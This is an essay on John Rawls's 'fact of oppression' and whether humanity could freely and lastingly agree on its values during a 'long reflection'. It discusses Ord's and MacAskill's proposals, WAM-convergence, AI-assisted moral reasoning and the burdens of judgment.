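# The fact of oppression and whether a civilization-wide moral convergence could be free

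## Rawls's problem and the proposal that humanity agree on its values

The fact of oppression is a claim by the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) that a society can stay united on one religious, philosophical or moral view of life only if the state uses its power oppressively to keep it so. Rawls was writing about single democratic countries. Some philosophers who study the long-term future have since proposed that humanity should take centuries or longer to work out what is good before it does anything irreversible, and some of them hope that people would end up agreeing. If Rawls's claim also holds for a civilization, such an agreement would last only if it were maintained by force.

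### The problem of *Political Liberalism*

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defends equal basic liberties and an economy that works to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the last part of the book argues that a just society would be stable because what its citizens think just would fit with what they value. Rawls later found an inconsistency in this argument. It assumed that citizens would share much the same moral outlook, but the liberties he defended would let them think for themselves, and he came to believe that people who do so will not keep sharing one outlook. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he started again from that conclusion.

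Rawls's problem is that citizens with different beliefs must live under one law. That law must either establish a national church or not, and the constitution must either permit abortion or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* divides the problem into legitimacy and stability. Legitimacy concerns how a democratic people may force everyone to obey one law when many of them reject the beliefs of those who made it. Stability concerns why someone in the minority would obey willingly. On legitimacy, Rawls held that the use of political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Their endorsement must also be free, so it does not count if somebody dominates them, manipulates them or keeps them uninformed.

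Rawls's answer to both parts uses a few key terms. A *comprehensive doctrine* is a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers what is valuable in life as a whole, not only political institutions. A practising Catholic's faith, for example, affects how she marries, spends Sundays and buries her parents, as well as how she votes. Secular views can be just as broad. A utilitarian applies the single principle of maximizing utility to private conduct, constitutions and foreign policy.

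*Free institutions* are those that secure the basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, speech and association. Under them, a Catholic can stop going to Mass, explain why in the local paper and join a Buddhist group without losing her vote.

Rawls expected people under free institutions to go on holding different comprehensive doctrines, and he did not attribute this to stupidity or selfishness. He called the lasting diversity of reasonable comprehensive doctrines *reasonable pluralism*. Suppose two sisters grow up in the same house and go to the same school, and one becomes a devout Muslim and the other an atheist. Each thinks the other is mistaken, but neither wants the law to change the other's mind. Like the sisters, reasonable citizens may be sure that they have the truth, but they will not use the state to impose it on people who are equally willing to live by fair terms. They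 also accept that conscientious people can answer the deepest questions differently, for reasons Rawls called the burdens of judgment.

The sisters can share a *political conception of justice*, a moral view that covers only a society's basic institutions and that people with different comprehensive doctrines can accept. Both can agree that nobody should lose the vote because of her religion without settling whether God exists. Rawls drew the content of this conception from ideas already present in the public life of democracies, chiefly that citizens are free and equal and should cooperate on fair terms, rather than from a compromise between Islam and atheism.

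Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for cases where people support such a conception from within their own comprehensive doctrines. The Muslim sister may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while the atheist supports it because she thinks nobody has authority over another person's mind. The Stanford entry gives the historical example of the Second Vatican Council, which in 1965 declared a right to religious freedom on Catholic grounds, basing it on the dignity of the human person as known through revelation and reason.

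An overlapping consensus differs from a truce, which Rawls called a *modus vivendi*. In a truce, each side keeps the peace because it is too weak to win, so the peace may end when the balance of power shifts. Citizens in an overlapping consensus regard the shared rules as their first choice and would keep to them even if their group came to power. Rawls thought a free society's best hope for stability was for people to agree on the rules they live under while still disagreeing about what life is for, though he did not claim that every liberal society could achieve such a consensus or that it would always last.

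A person can justify her moral beliefs by seeking *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which her principles and considered judgments fit together after due reflection. Suppose a man who believes that promises bind without exception is on his way to a lunch he has promised to attend when he sees an injured cyclist, and he has no doubt that he should stop. His principle and judgment conflict, so he has to revise one of them (most people would add an exception to the principle) and then try the result on other cases. No belief is exempt from revision. Rawls called the equilibrium *narrow* when it fits together only the beliefs a person began with, and *wide* when she has also worked through the major rival theories. Wide reflective equilibrium is an ideal that nobody fully reaches, and its definition does not require that two people who approached it would agree.

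### The long reflection

The proposal that humanity agree on its values came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Two of the movement's founders, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, developed the best-known versions of the proposal.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He credits this diagnosis to the astronomer Carl Sagan in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. *What is existential security*, a collection of passages from *The Precipice* with commentary, sets out his three-phase remedy. Humanity first reaches existential security, then undertakes the Long Reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential.

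Existential security is a condition in which the risk of extinction, or of a collapse or dystopia without recovery, is low and stays low. Ord illustrates why the risk must stay low by comparing two cases. At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Only a civilization with something like this falling risk can safely take its time to think.

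Humanity would then consider which future would be best. Ord's ultimate aim is a final answer to that question, according to passages collected on an effective altruism forum in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He thinks people need not wait for that answer before taking an irreversible step, as long as they are sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what they are aiming at. He guesses that the reflection would last centuries or more, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress continued, and compares it to the Renaissance. In the meantime, humanity should keep its options open and avoid *lock-in*, in which some values or institutions become very hard for later people to change.

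An interviewer asked Ord whether this might just turn into politics. He replied that the standard would have to be very high, requiring a consensus that people in a thousand years could be expected to agree with, rather than an outcome decided by the current balance of power. Rawls had rejected the truce for much the same reason. But Rawls wanted lasting agreement on a constitution, while Ord wants it on the best kind of future for humanity.

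In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill argues that people of every age have been confident of things that later generations found abominable, and that the present is unlikely to be an exception. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill therefore proposes that before humanity spreads to the stars and takes its mistakes along, it should cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then research what is of value. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is a short time for a species that may last for billions of years.

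MacAskill calls the long reflection a "convergent goal" because he thinks people with different values can agree now to pursue it. Whatever someone values, she has reason to want the future to be in the hands of people who know more, reason better and empathize more readily. This is close to an overlapping consensus, except that people agree on a research project rather than a constitution. He is more guarded about whether they would agree on the results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, from the same year, he says that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they did not, he would grow more suspicious of the idea of a correct view. He also allows for a compromise in which part of civilization pursues art and flourishing as people now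 understand them and other parts pursue something like pure bliss.

Nobody has settled how long the period should be. The forum's encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, lists several estimates: Ord's centuries or more, MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years, from the second of his interviews, and the writer Wei Dai's "thousands or millions of years". The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred (2024), *Long Reflection Reading List*, thinks that instead of occupying a separate period, reflection might continue into the deep future and take up new questions as they arise. The economist Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, called the whole plan spectacularly bad. One reader of MichaelA's page supposed that a totalitarian world government could hold everyone to it, but assumed that nobody intended one.

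### WAM-convergence

Ord and MacAskill were fairly vague about what a successful agreement would consist of. In August 2025, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill gave a more exact account in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people in power would come to see correctly what a good future consists of and have a significant motive to bring it about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or *WAM-convergence*.

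"Widespread" refers to most of the people who hold power, who may be a minority of the population. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if those who expect such convergence are right, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because the dictator would work out what is valuable and come to want it.

The word "accurate" rules out agreement on a mistaken view, such as a world in which everyone accepted slavery. It seems to presuppose moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a position that philosophers call moral realism. For readers who doubt that there are such facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that an accurate view might be the one that some idealised version of those readers would prefer. Either way the standard is demanding, since they think that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value that humanity could achieve.

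The third part, motivation, is included because people can believe that they ought to give money to charity and still not give any. For WAM-convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill require people to be motivated by the good *de dicto*, that is, by whatever turns out to be best. A woman who works to relieve poverty and believes that this is the best thing she could do has this motivation if she would change course on learning that something else was better. If she would carry on regardless, she cares about helping the poor, which may happen to be best, and philosophers call her motive *de re*.

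The "reasonably good conditions" are those in which no major obstacle, such as an early lock-in, stands in the way of a great future once most people want one. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect WAM-convergence even under good conditions, and they put more hope in bargains between groups that still disagree.

WAM-convergence requires a shared and detailed view of what makes the whole future good, which in Rawls's terms is a comprehensive doctrine, or very nearly one. The two sisters' agreement about religious freedom, even if sincere, would fall well short of WAM-convergence, because they would still disagree about what a good future contains. The definition also doesn't specify how people come to agree, so a ruling class that had drilled its members in the correct view from childhood could meet it as well as one that had reached that view through argument.

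### What advanced AI adds

In his 2018 sketch, MacAskill assumed "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" but said little about where it would come from. Advanced AI is the obvious candidate. Forethought's essay describes a world in which thinking takes so few resources that each person could run billions of reflection processes, each simulating what she would conclude after reflecting for millions of years from a particular starting point. The equivalent of ten thousand years of debate might then take far less time.

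Moral disagreement may also persist largely because ethics is too hard for human brains. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Some disagreements that look moral are really about facts. Two people may disagree over legal euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society, and a system that could predict those effects well might end the dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that these considerations have real but limited force.

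People also have to choose how much of the work to hand over to AI systems. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell a very capable AI system to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people keep judging right and wrong themselves, or hand over that judgment only gradually over a very long time. In 2024 Aldred described the long reflection as "a democratic reflective process aided by advanced AI". AI-assisted reflection in this sense is moral thinking in which people rely on AI systems for facts, arguments, criticism or advice.

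Would people who reflected in this way come to agree on what is good? If they did, would the agreement be free, when machines had mediated so much of the thinking behind it? Could it last across generations without the force that Rawls thought it would need?

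## What the fact of oppression says

Rawls stated the fact of oppression several times between 1987 and 2001, not always in the same words. The wording affects whether his claim implies that a civilization-wide agreement would need force to last. In most versions, a society needs oppression to keep its members in agreement. In a few, he seems to mean that it needs oppression to bring them to agree at all, which would count against the long reflection from the start.

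### How Rawls worded it

In *Justice As Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, Rawls (1985) proposed that a democracy's public conception of justice should be independent, as far as possible, of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) gave a reason for this. Modern democracies, he wrote, originated in the Wars of Religion after the Reformation, and their citizens hold conflicting views about the meaning, value and purpose of human life. He expected this diversity to persist, and perhaps increase, for as long as citizens kept their basic rights. Public agreement on one general and comprehensive view, he wrote, "could be maintained only by the oppressive use of state power". In a footnote to that sentence, he listed seven facts about democratic societies and put the point more loosely, writing that agreement on a single comprehensive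 doctrine "presupposes" oppressive state power.

Rawls returned to the claim in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), an essay answering readers who suspected that an overlapping consensus made political philosophy "political" in the wrong way. He stated it again in the first lecture of *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he called it "the fact of oppression."

His last version is in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), where he wrote that "a continuing shared adherence to one comprehensive doctrine" can last only if the state uses its power oppressively. He said this brings official crimes, brutality and cruelty, and afterwards the corruption of religion, philosophy and science. He thought the Inquisition was no accident in a society united by the Catholic faith, and that a society united on a secular view, such as utilitarianism or the moral views of Immanuel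 Kant or John Stuart Mill, would also need the sanctions of state power "to remain so".

Rawls applied the fact of oppression to his own theory too. *A Theory of Justice* had mentioned a possible extension of its account of justice into a more general moral view, "rightness as fairness". In the *Restatement*, Rawls held that uniting a democracy around that view would require oppression, just as uniting it around the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther would.

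### What each part of the claim covers

Rawls did not specify how many years "continuing" means. In the 1987 essay he wrote of unity lasting "from one generation to the next", which suggests the test is whether children who took no part in the original agreement come to accept it as their parents did. A whole country could agree for ten years after a revolution without contradicting him.

Citizens generally have to share the doctrine, and they can't leave a country as easily as members can leave a club. A monastery might keep to one rule for eight hundred years without police, because newcomers choose to join and monks who lose their faith can go home. Rawls treated political society as closed, meaning that people enter it by birth and leave it by death. He also denied that a right to emigrate makes a citizen's acceptance of political authority voluntary. A whole civilization would be even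 more strictly closed, because a dissenter would have nowhere to emigrate to.

"Oppressive" is narrower than "coercive". Rawls thought all political power was coercive, including a police officer's power to stop a drunk driver. For him, a government uses its power oppressively when it overrides basic liberties, for instance by closing a church or banning a book to keep citizens committed to the approved view. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus specifies in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* (1999) that this power is used against competing doctrines that are themselves reasonable. As worded, Rawls's claim is only about the state, so it doesn't cover pressure on people's beliefs from employers, parents or AI advisers, though such pressure may also make an agreement unfree.

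The word "only" means that oppression is claimed to be necessary for lasting unity, not sufficient. A government may burn books for a century and still fail to keep everyone in one faith.

The word "maintained" matters most for the long reflection. An agreement must exist before it can be maintained, so on this wording people might come to agree without force, which would be needed only to keep them in agreement. Rawls's phrase about utilitarians and Kantians needing sanctions "to remain so" fits this reading. The looser footnote of 1987 fits it less well, as does a passage late in the *Restatement*, where Rawls called a free democratic society united on any comprehensive doctrine utopian in the bad sense and added that "achieving it" would require the oppressive use of state power. Gaus also takes him to mean that any successful attempt to unite society on one doctrine requires such power.

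The late passage is weaker evidence than it looks. Rawls was discussing a well-ordered society, which in his theory must win the allegiance of people who grow up in it, so achieving one includes sustaining it. He was also asking what reformers could aim for in a democracy whose citizens already disagree. A government that tried to unite those citizens in one view would have to suppress some of them. But that does not mean suppression would be needed for people to reach the same view by their own thinking, with no government aiming at it.

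Rawls doubted that free people would reach the same view at all. He called this the fact of reasonable pluralism, listed it separately from the fact of oppression, and explained it by the burdens of judgment. Evidence against one of these facts may not count against the other. Suppose AI-assisted debate brought everyone alive to the same view of the good by 2200. Rawls would have been wrong, at least for a time, to expect lasting diversity. He could still be right that the agreement would not outlast those people's grandchildren without force.

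### Doctrines that forbid coercion

The claim that a society needs the police to stay united on one doctrine sounds odd when the doctrine is liberal, because such a doctrine forbids using them for that purpose. In Rawls's account, Kant's liberalism rests on an ideal of autonomy and Mill's on an ideal of individuality. A person who holds either ideal wants people to govern their own lives, and would be appalled to see the police force her neighbours to conform to it.

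Rawls addressed this puzzle in a footnote to the first lecture of his 1993 book. He agreed that Kant's and Mill's doctrines rule out such sanctions, but replied that a society in which everyone held one of them could not last long.

The reply follows from things Rawls wrote elsewhere. Suppose every adult in a country accepts Mill's ideal of individuality. They accordingly protect the press, the churches and the universities, and let their children read what they like. Some of the children become Catholics, others become Marxists, and many come to value individuality less than their parents do. The parents can tolerate these new views and lose the country's agreement on Mill's ideal, or suppress them and abandon the ideal themselves. In an essay added to the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) drew this conclusion about his own earlier work, regarding the like-minded liberal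 society of *A Theory of Justice* as impossible.

According to the fact of oppression, lasting unity requires oppression, so either the state oppresses people or their agreement eventually breaks up. This doesn't imply that people who agree today must be victims of force, or that a free agreement has to turn into a tyranny, since the agreement might dissolve instead.

A society's doctrine determines whether it can accept oppression to maintain agreement or must let the agreement go. Citizens faithful to Kant or Mill must let it go, and a state that enforced their views could preserve at most the outward form of those views. The principle of utility, however, does not forbid suppressing a rival view if doing so would produce more happiness overall. A utilitarian government could therefore become an oppressor without abandoning its principle, but it would have to be sure that suppression would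 have that effect.

For those who hope for moral convergence, it is better for agreement to dissolve than to be maintained by oppression. A civilization that came to agree freely and later drifted apart would not have wronged anyone by doing so. But if it had taken irreversible steps while it agreed, such as settling other galaxies according to a single plan, its descendants would be locked into a future designed around a view they had given up.

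In a footnote to the 1987 essay, Rawls endorsed a similar claim by Kant, who predicted that a single state ruling the whole world would either become despotic or keep suffering civil wars between its regions. Kant's prediction is about shared government rather than shared belief, and humanity might share a moral view while living under two hundred governments. But it does show that Rawls expected holding people together by force to be no easier on a larger scale. If the long reflection needed a world government to protect it, both Kant's prediction and the fact of oppression would apply to it.

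### How much support the claim has

Rawls called the claim a fact, but he based it on common knowledge rather than deducing it. In the 1987 footnote he placed it in "the common sense political sociology of democratic societies", which people know from their shared history and from the evident features of their political culture and present circumstances. He also included there that a stable democracy needs the willing support of a substantial majority of its politically active citizens, and that democracy depends on reasonably favourable economic and technological conditions. A well-read voter could assert any of these without doing a study. Rawls extended the claim from medieval Catholicism to secular philosophies as a supposition, writing "we suppose".

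Rawls was looking for a conception of justice that could win free and willing support in a modern democracy. The premise that no comprehensive doctrine could unite such a country without force allowed him to set all of them aside, including the liberal ones he found attractive, and look for a basis that citizens with different doctrines might share. He did not need to show that the premise held for every possible society.

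The fact of oppression has to be a much stronger claim to cover 10 billion people who debate for 10,000 years with the help of machines. Rawls's text gives some support for extending it this far, since he described the diversity of doctrines as a permanent feature of democratic culture and not a historical condition that would soon pass. But people may have to revise what they know from present circumstances when circumstances change, and no society in the historical record has reflected under anything like the conditions that Ord and MacAskill imagine.

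Rawls thought that the fact of oppression needed explaining. He asked why state power should be necessary to overcome diversity, and why conscientious people who reason with one another do not come to agree. His answer was the burdens of judgment. If that answer also holds for people with far better evidence and far more time, the fact of oppression probably applies to them too. Otherwise, the claim is only a generalization from the past, which is weak support for a prediction about unprecedented conditions.

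### Agreement that stifles

In the 1987 footnote, Rawls also wrote that a comprehensive doctrine widely shared in a society "tends to become oppressive and stifling". This is easy to confuse with the fact of oppression, which is the claim that a state has to use force to keep people in agreement. In the claim about stifling, people agree first, perhaps without any pressure, and their agreement then makes life worse.

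Rawls did not explain how this happens, but a hypothetical small town illustrates it. Everybody attends the same church, including the headmaster and the owner of the only factory. No law requires attendance. A young woman who has stopped believing keeps quiet because she would lose friends, and possibly her job, if she spoke up. Her silence helps convince the next doubter that he is the only one.

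The claim about stifling is the weaker of the two, since "tends" allows for exceptions, and Rawls left it out of the five general facts in the *Restatement*. It is still a problem for the disjunction, because the town's agreement might last for generations without any official ever punishing an unbeliever. Rawls could answer that social pressure never keeps a whole modern society in agreement for long, since people in large cities can find others who share their doubts. Or he could count the pressure as oppression, but then he would have to drop the word "state" from his claim. A civilization that agreed on what is good and had no outsiders would resemble the town more than the city in this respect.

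### What people would have to agree on

The fact of oppression applies to agreement on a comprehensive doctrine, and moral views vary greatly in how comprehensive they are. Rawls's *Political Liberalism* distinguishes two degrees. A *fully comprehensive* doctrine covers all recognized values and virtues within one fairly precise system. A *partially comprehensive* view covers some, but not all, nonpolitical values and connects them loosely. Rawls thought that perhaps most citizens have no systematic doctrine, and Gaus agrees that few people have an all-embracing philosophy of life. So somebody would have to give most citizens a systematic doctrine before a society could unite on a fully comprehensive one.

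One can arrange the possible objects of agreement as a ladder, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| What people agree on | Example | Does the fact of oppression cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A single precept | Slavery is wrong | No |
| A political conception of justice | Citizens have equal basic liberties whatever their religion | No |
| A partially comprehensive view | Friendship, knowledge and relief from suffering are good, in no fixed order | Probably, though less force might be enough |
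| A fully comprehensive doctrine | Maximize utility in private life, law and foreign policy | Yes |

A shared precept can last without anyone suppressing its critics. Rawls himself gave the rejection of slavery as an example of a settled conviction. Slavery had caused the American Civil War, yet by his time nobody was willing to defend it. Governments still use force to punish the act of enslaving others, but in the United States anyone is free to publish an argument for slavery, and the conviction survives. Gaus gives further examples of beliefs that people can hold without deriving them from a larger doctrine, such as that stealing is wrong and that children should respect their parents. People who disagree about almost everything else share these beliefs, and many hold them as bare intuitions.

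Gaus, however, thinks the important distinction is between beliefs that reasonable people dispute and beliefs that they do not, rather than between broad and narrow beliefs. He remarks that Rawls was one of the few who denied that people who work hard deserve more than those who do not, a belief as narrow as the belief that stealing is wrong. If Gaus is right, the ladder is only a rough guide, but it is still useful because a broad doctrine gives people more to dispute. Suppose a doctrine consists of 100 claims and 99 percent of people accept each one. If their doubts were independent, only about 37 percent would accept the whole doctrine. Real beliefs cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but near-unanimity about each part does not guarantee near-unanimity about the whole.

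An overlapping consensus is agreement on a political conception of justice. A devout Muslim and her atheist sister can both support religious freedom while each remains convinced that the other is wrong about God. The state still enforces the laws, but it has no doctrine to protect and no heretics to find. Rawls was looking for this kind of unity, which free people could maintain. Gaus objects that Rawls overestimated how much such a consensus can contain, since reasonable people also disagree about most political questions, and what they do share is abstract. His objection is a reason to expect less from an overlapping consensus, but it doesn't support the idea that people could freely agree on something broader.

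It is less clear how the fact of oppression applies to a partially comprehensive view. Rawls wrote that no doctrine, "whether fully or partially comprehensive", can be one that all citizens agree to use to settle the basic questions of justice, so he evidently did not think that making a doctrine vaguer would secure agreement. Yet a state that wanted its citizens to go on valuing friendship and knowledge would have much less to suppress than one that wanted them all to be utilitarians. A monk and a banker can both accept the short list in the table and still live quite differently, because they rank its items differently.

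A bargain between rival views requires even less agreement than a single shared precept, because the parties need not share any moral belief. MacAskill's compromise, in which one part of civilization pursues art and flourishing and another pursues pure bliss, could be such a bargain. Each side would keep its own doctrine and accept the division because it expected to lose more by fighting. The fact of oppression does not apply to this kind of arrangement, but Rawls objected to it on other grounds. He called a consensus founded only on self-interest or group interest "inevitably fragile", since it depends on circumstances that may change. If the two parts of civilization came to regard their division as fair, and would keep to it even after one grew much stronger, their bargain would have become an overlapping consensus.

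WAM-convergence requires agreement on something close to a comprehensive doctrine, because the people who share the view must be able to rank possible futures. An unranked list of good things would not be enough, since someone who could not rank art against bliss would not know which to aim for. The shared view may not be fully comprehensive, since a correct account of the best future could leave open how a person should treat her friends or whether she should pray. But it is still far closer to utilitarianism than to a political conception of justice.

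This case differs from the one Rawls described because only most of the people in power have to hold the view. If the rest of the population kept its own doctrines, society would not be united on any doctrine, and the fact of oppression, strictly speaking, would not apply. The rulers would then be using state power to realize a doctrine that many citizens rejected. Rawls objected to that on grounds of legitimacy, and his objection holds however long the rulers agree with each other.

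WAM-convergence also has to be accurate, but Rawls made no exception for true doctrines. In the *Restatement*, he considered someone who rejects constitutional government because they believe there is no salvation outside the Church, as Pope Boniface VIII had declared in 1302. Rawls replied that it would be unreasonable to force this doctrine on other citizens, and that one can say so without calling it false. His reply addresses what a state may do, but leaves open what people would go on believing if the state did nothing. Chemists have agreed on the periodic table for generations without being forced to, and Rawls himself remarked that conscientious reasoning seems to lead to agreement in natural science, at least in the long run. A correct moral view might keep people's assent in the same way if the reasons for it were as plain to everyone who looked. Whether they could be that plain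 depends on why people who reason freely disagree about morality.

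## Why free reasoning is expected to end in disagreement

Rawls's burdens of judgment affect even people who reason well and in good faith, and freedom does not remove them, so free people can be expected to go on disagreeing. Morton (2018), in *Pragmatism, Pluralism, and the Burdens of Judgment*, treats the fact of oppression as a corollary of this expectation. The fact of oppression is therefore no more secure than the expectation it follows from.

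### The argument in five premises

Rawls did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. A society keeps its free institutions from one generation to the next.
2. People who live under free institutions reason subject to the burdens of judgment.
3. People who reason subject to these burdens go on disagreeing about comprehensive questions.
4. Only suppression could keep them from disagreeing.
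5. Only the state can suppress disagreement across a whole society.

A society can therefore stay united on one comprehensive doctrine only if its state suppresses the others, and a state that does this closes down free institutions.

Suppression may not be the only thing that keeps people in agreement. People in a remote valley may share a faith because they have never met anyone who rejects it, though this could hardly happen in a modern society with a free press. The state may also not be the only force that can suppress dissent on a large scale, since employers and neighbours can do a good deal of it. But neither doubt would matter if free people came to agree, because there would then be no dissent to suppress. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that disagreement lasts.

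### The six burdens

In the second lecture of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls asked what could make reasonable people disagree. He left out prejudice, self-interest and wilfulness, though he knew they cause plenty of disagreement. He listed six other sources and did not claim the list was complete.

Evidence can be conflicting and hard to assess. Two voters may agree that a state should execute murderers only if executions save innocent lives. Homicide rates also depend on policing, poverty and the age of the population, so one voter may read the figures as evidence of deterrence while the other sees none.

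People who agree about which considerations are relevant may give them different weights. Two doctors might agree that a law on assisted dying should respect a dying patient's wishes and protect frail people from pressure by their relatives. They might also expect a proposed law to have the same effects. One would still vote for it because she cares more about patients' wishes, and the other against it because he cares more about preventing pressure.

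Concepts are vague and have hard cases. Suppose a man's brain has stopped working for good, but a ventilator keeps his heart beating. His surgeon believes he is dead and wants to give his kidneys to two patients who need them. His sister believes he is alive as long as his heart beats, and that the surgeon would be killing him. Another scan would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what "dead" means.

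A person's experience over her life affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values. Rawls thought that people in a modern society, with its many occupations and ethnic groups, have experiences different enough to make their judgments diverge. For example, a retired police officer may support searching people in the street without evidence because she remembers the knives she found, while a teacher may oppose it because officers searched him eleven times before he was twenty.

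Different kinds of moral consideration often support each side of a question. A father can spend his savings on his daughter's university fees or on mosquito nets that would probably save several strangers' children from malaria. His duty to his daughter and the good he could do for strangers are not amounts of the same thing, so it is hard for him to reach an overall judgment.

Finally, no society has room for every value. Rawls connected this point with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some genuine goods cannot exist together. For example, closing shops on Sundays gives families and shop workers a shared day of rest, but it takes away people's freedom to trade that day. People who value both goods still have to decide how far to limit each.

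These disputes are about single questions, while the third premise is about whole doctrines. Two of Morton's terms help connect them. A "Burdening Issue" is a matter on which reasonable people can adopt incompatible views, and a "Basic Stance" is the view someone adopts on it. Whether the experience of prayer is evidence of God might be a Burdening Issue. Two people who take different stances on it may end up in different religions, or one of them in none, without either having broken a rule of reasoning. A comprehensive doctrine includes or presupposes stances on a great many of these issues, and people can disagree about any of them.

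### What would make the disagreement last

The burdens of judgment explain why people disagree today, but showing that they will still disagree in 10,000 years requires a further premise, because the burdens can be real but temporary. Rawls thought that four of them (complex evidence, disagreement about its weight, vague concepts and differences of experience) affect theoretical as well as moral reasoning. In the 1920s, geologists disagreed about whether continents move. Their evidence was hard to assess, they weighed it differently, and those who worked in the southern hemisphere tended to be more sympathetic to the idea. By the early 1970s, most geologists had accepted that continents move, and no government had needed to silence the doubters.

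Rawls thought that centuries of conflict over religion and morality confirmed how hard it is to agree. Lister (2008), in *The Missing History of Political Liberalism*, replies that this history can't show by itself that reasonable people must disagree, because too much of it was obviously unreasonable. The armies of the Thirty Years War, for example, were not trying to reason with each other.

Disagreement would be permanent if values had no single correct order. If Berlin was right that they have none, people could debate the father's choice forever without finding a correct answer, though they might still come to agree by habit or imitation. But Rawls could not rely on this premise, because he wanted his political conception to be acceptable even to citizens who believed that God had put all goods in one true order. He also described the many reasonable doctrines as ones "not all of which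 can be true or right", which leaves open the possibility that one is.

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, whose criticism Morton discusses, think that anyone who believes in permanent disagreement is nonetheless committed to a view of this kind. Such a person has to distinguish disputes that people cannot resolve with their present resources from those that nobody could ever resolve. Talisse and Aikin argue that she cannot explain the difference without making a claim about the values themselves.

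Morton replies that she can refuse to draw the distinction. On his account, no dispute is irresolvable in principle, since the people involved may happen to adopt the same Basic Stances. But they may also adopt different ones, and he thinks this possibility is enough to undermine any hope of widespread agreement on comprehensive views. He adds that a pragmatist could explain why engineers agree more often than moralists by describing how each group works, though he admits he hasn't done this. Such a description might show whether moralists could adopt whatever makes engineers agree.

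The fourth burden, differences in people's experience, suggests a premise that doesn't depend on a theory of value. Free institutions keep leading people to live different lives, and some children will leave the doctrine they grew up in, as they did in the imagined country that had united on Mill's ideal. Disagreement could then last even if argument eventually resolved each dispute, because new dissenters would keep appearing.

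As a simple model, suppose that in each generation a fraction *w* of those who reject the majority's doctrine come to accept it, while a fraction *n* of those who accept it come to reject it. The share of dissenters settles at *n*/(*n* + *w*), where as many people leave the doctrine as join it. If *w* is 20 percent and *n* is 5 percent, a fifth of the population will dissent indefinitely, though the individual dissenters change. If argument persuaded more dissenters and upbringing kept more people in the doctrine, so that *w* were 49 percent and *n* were 1 percent, only one person in fifty would dissent.

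Rawls predicted that no doctrine would win over "all, or nearly all, citizens". In the model, whether this is right depends entirely on the two rates. The prediction holds in the first case and is doubtful in the second. Rawls did not estimate either rate, and there is no obvious reason for them to stay the same for thousands of years. The model therefore helps explain lasting disagreement but does not imply that it is inevitable. A change in how well people argue or how differently they live would alter the result.

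### Whether discussion makes people disagree more

The political philosopher Charles Larmore offers a bolder premise. In a passage of *The Morals of Modernity* (1996) that Lister quotes, he writes that discussion among reasonable people about the meaning of life and certain deep aspects of morality tends "naturally not toward consensus, but toward controversy". The more they talk, he says, the more they disagree, sometimes even with themselves. Where they seem to agree, he suspects they have misunderstood each other or not talked long enough. If Larmore is right, MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate would leave people disagreeing more than when they started.

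Most people have had conversations that fit this description. Two friends agree that loyalty is important, then discover as they talk that only one of them would lie to the police for a friend. But the conversation may have revealed their disagreement rather than caused it, and knowing exactly where they differ makes it easier to address. Some moral disputes also end in agreement, as the long dispute over slavery did. That doesn't refute Larmore's claim, which is limited to certain deep aspects of morality, but he would need a way to identify those aspects in advance, other than by noticing that people still argue about them.

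Larmore thinks people have been learning since the early modern period to expect free reasoning to end in disagreement, first about religion and then about life in general. He quotes as evidence the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne, who wrote that no two men ever judged alike about the same thing, and the revolutionary pamphleteer Thomas Paine, who believed that no two men who think at all think alike on points of doctrine.

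Lister argues that neither Montaigne nor Paine shared Larmore and Rawls's view that people can disagree reasonably and each remain entitled to their beliefs. Montaigne took disagreement as proof that human reason is feeble without God's grace. Paine thought the religions had nothing real to disagree about. He compared worshippers to children who each bring a parent a different present, such as a poem or a weed from the garden. The parent enjoys the variety and would be hurt only if the children fought over whose present was best.

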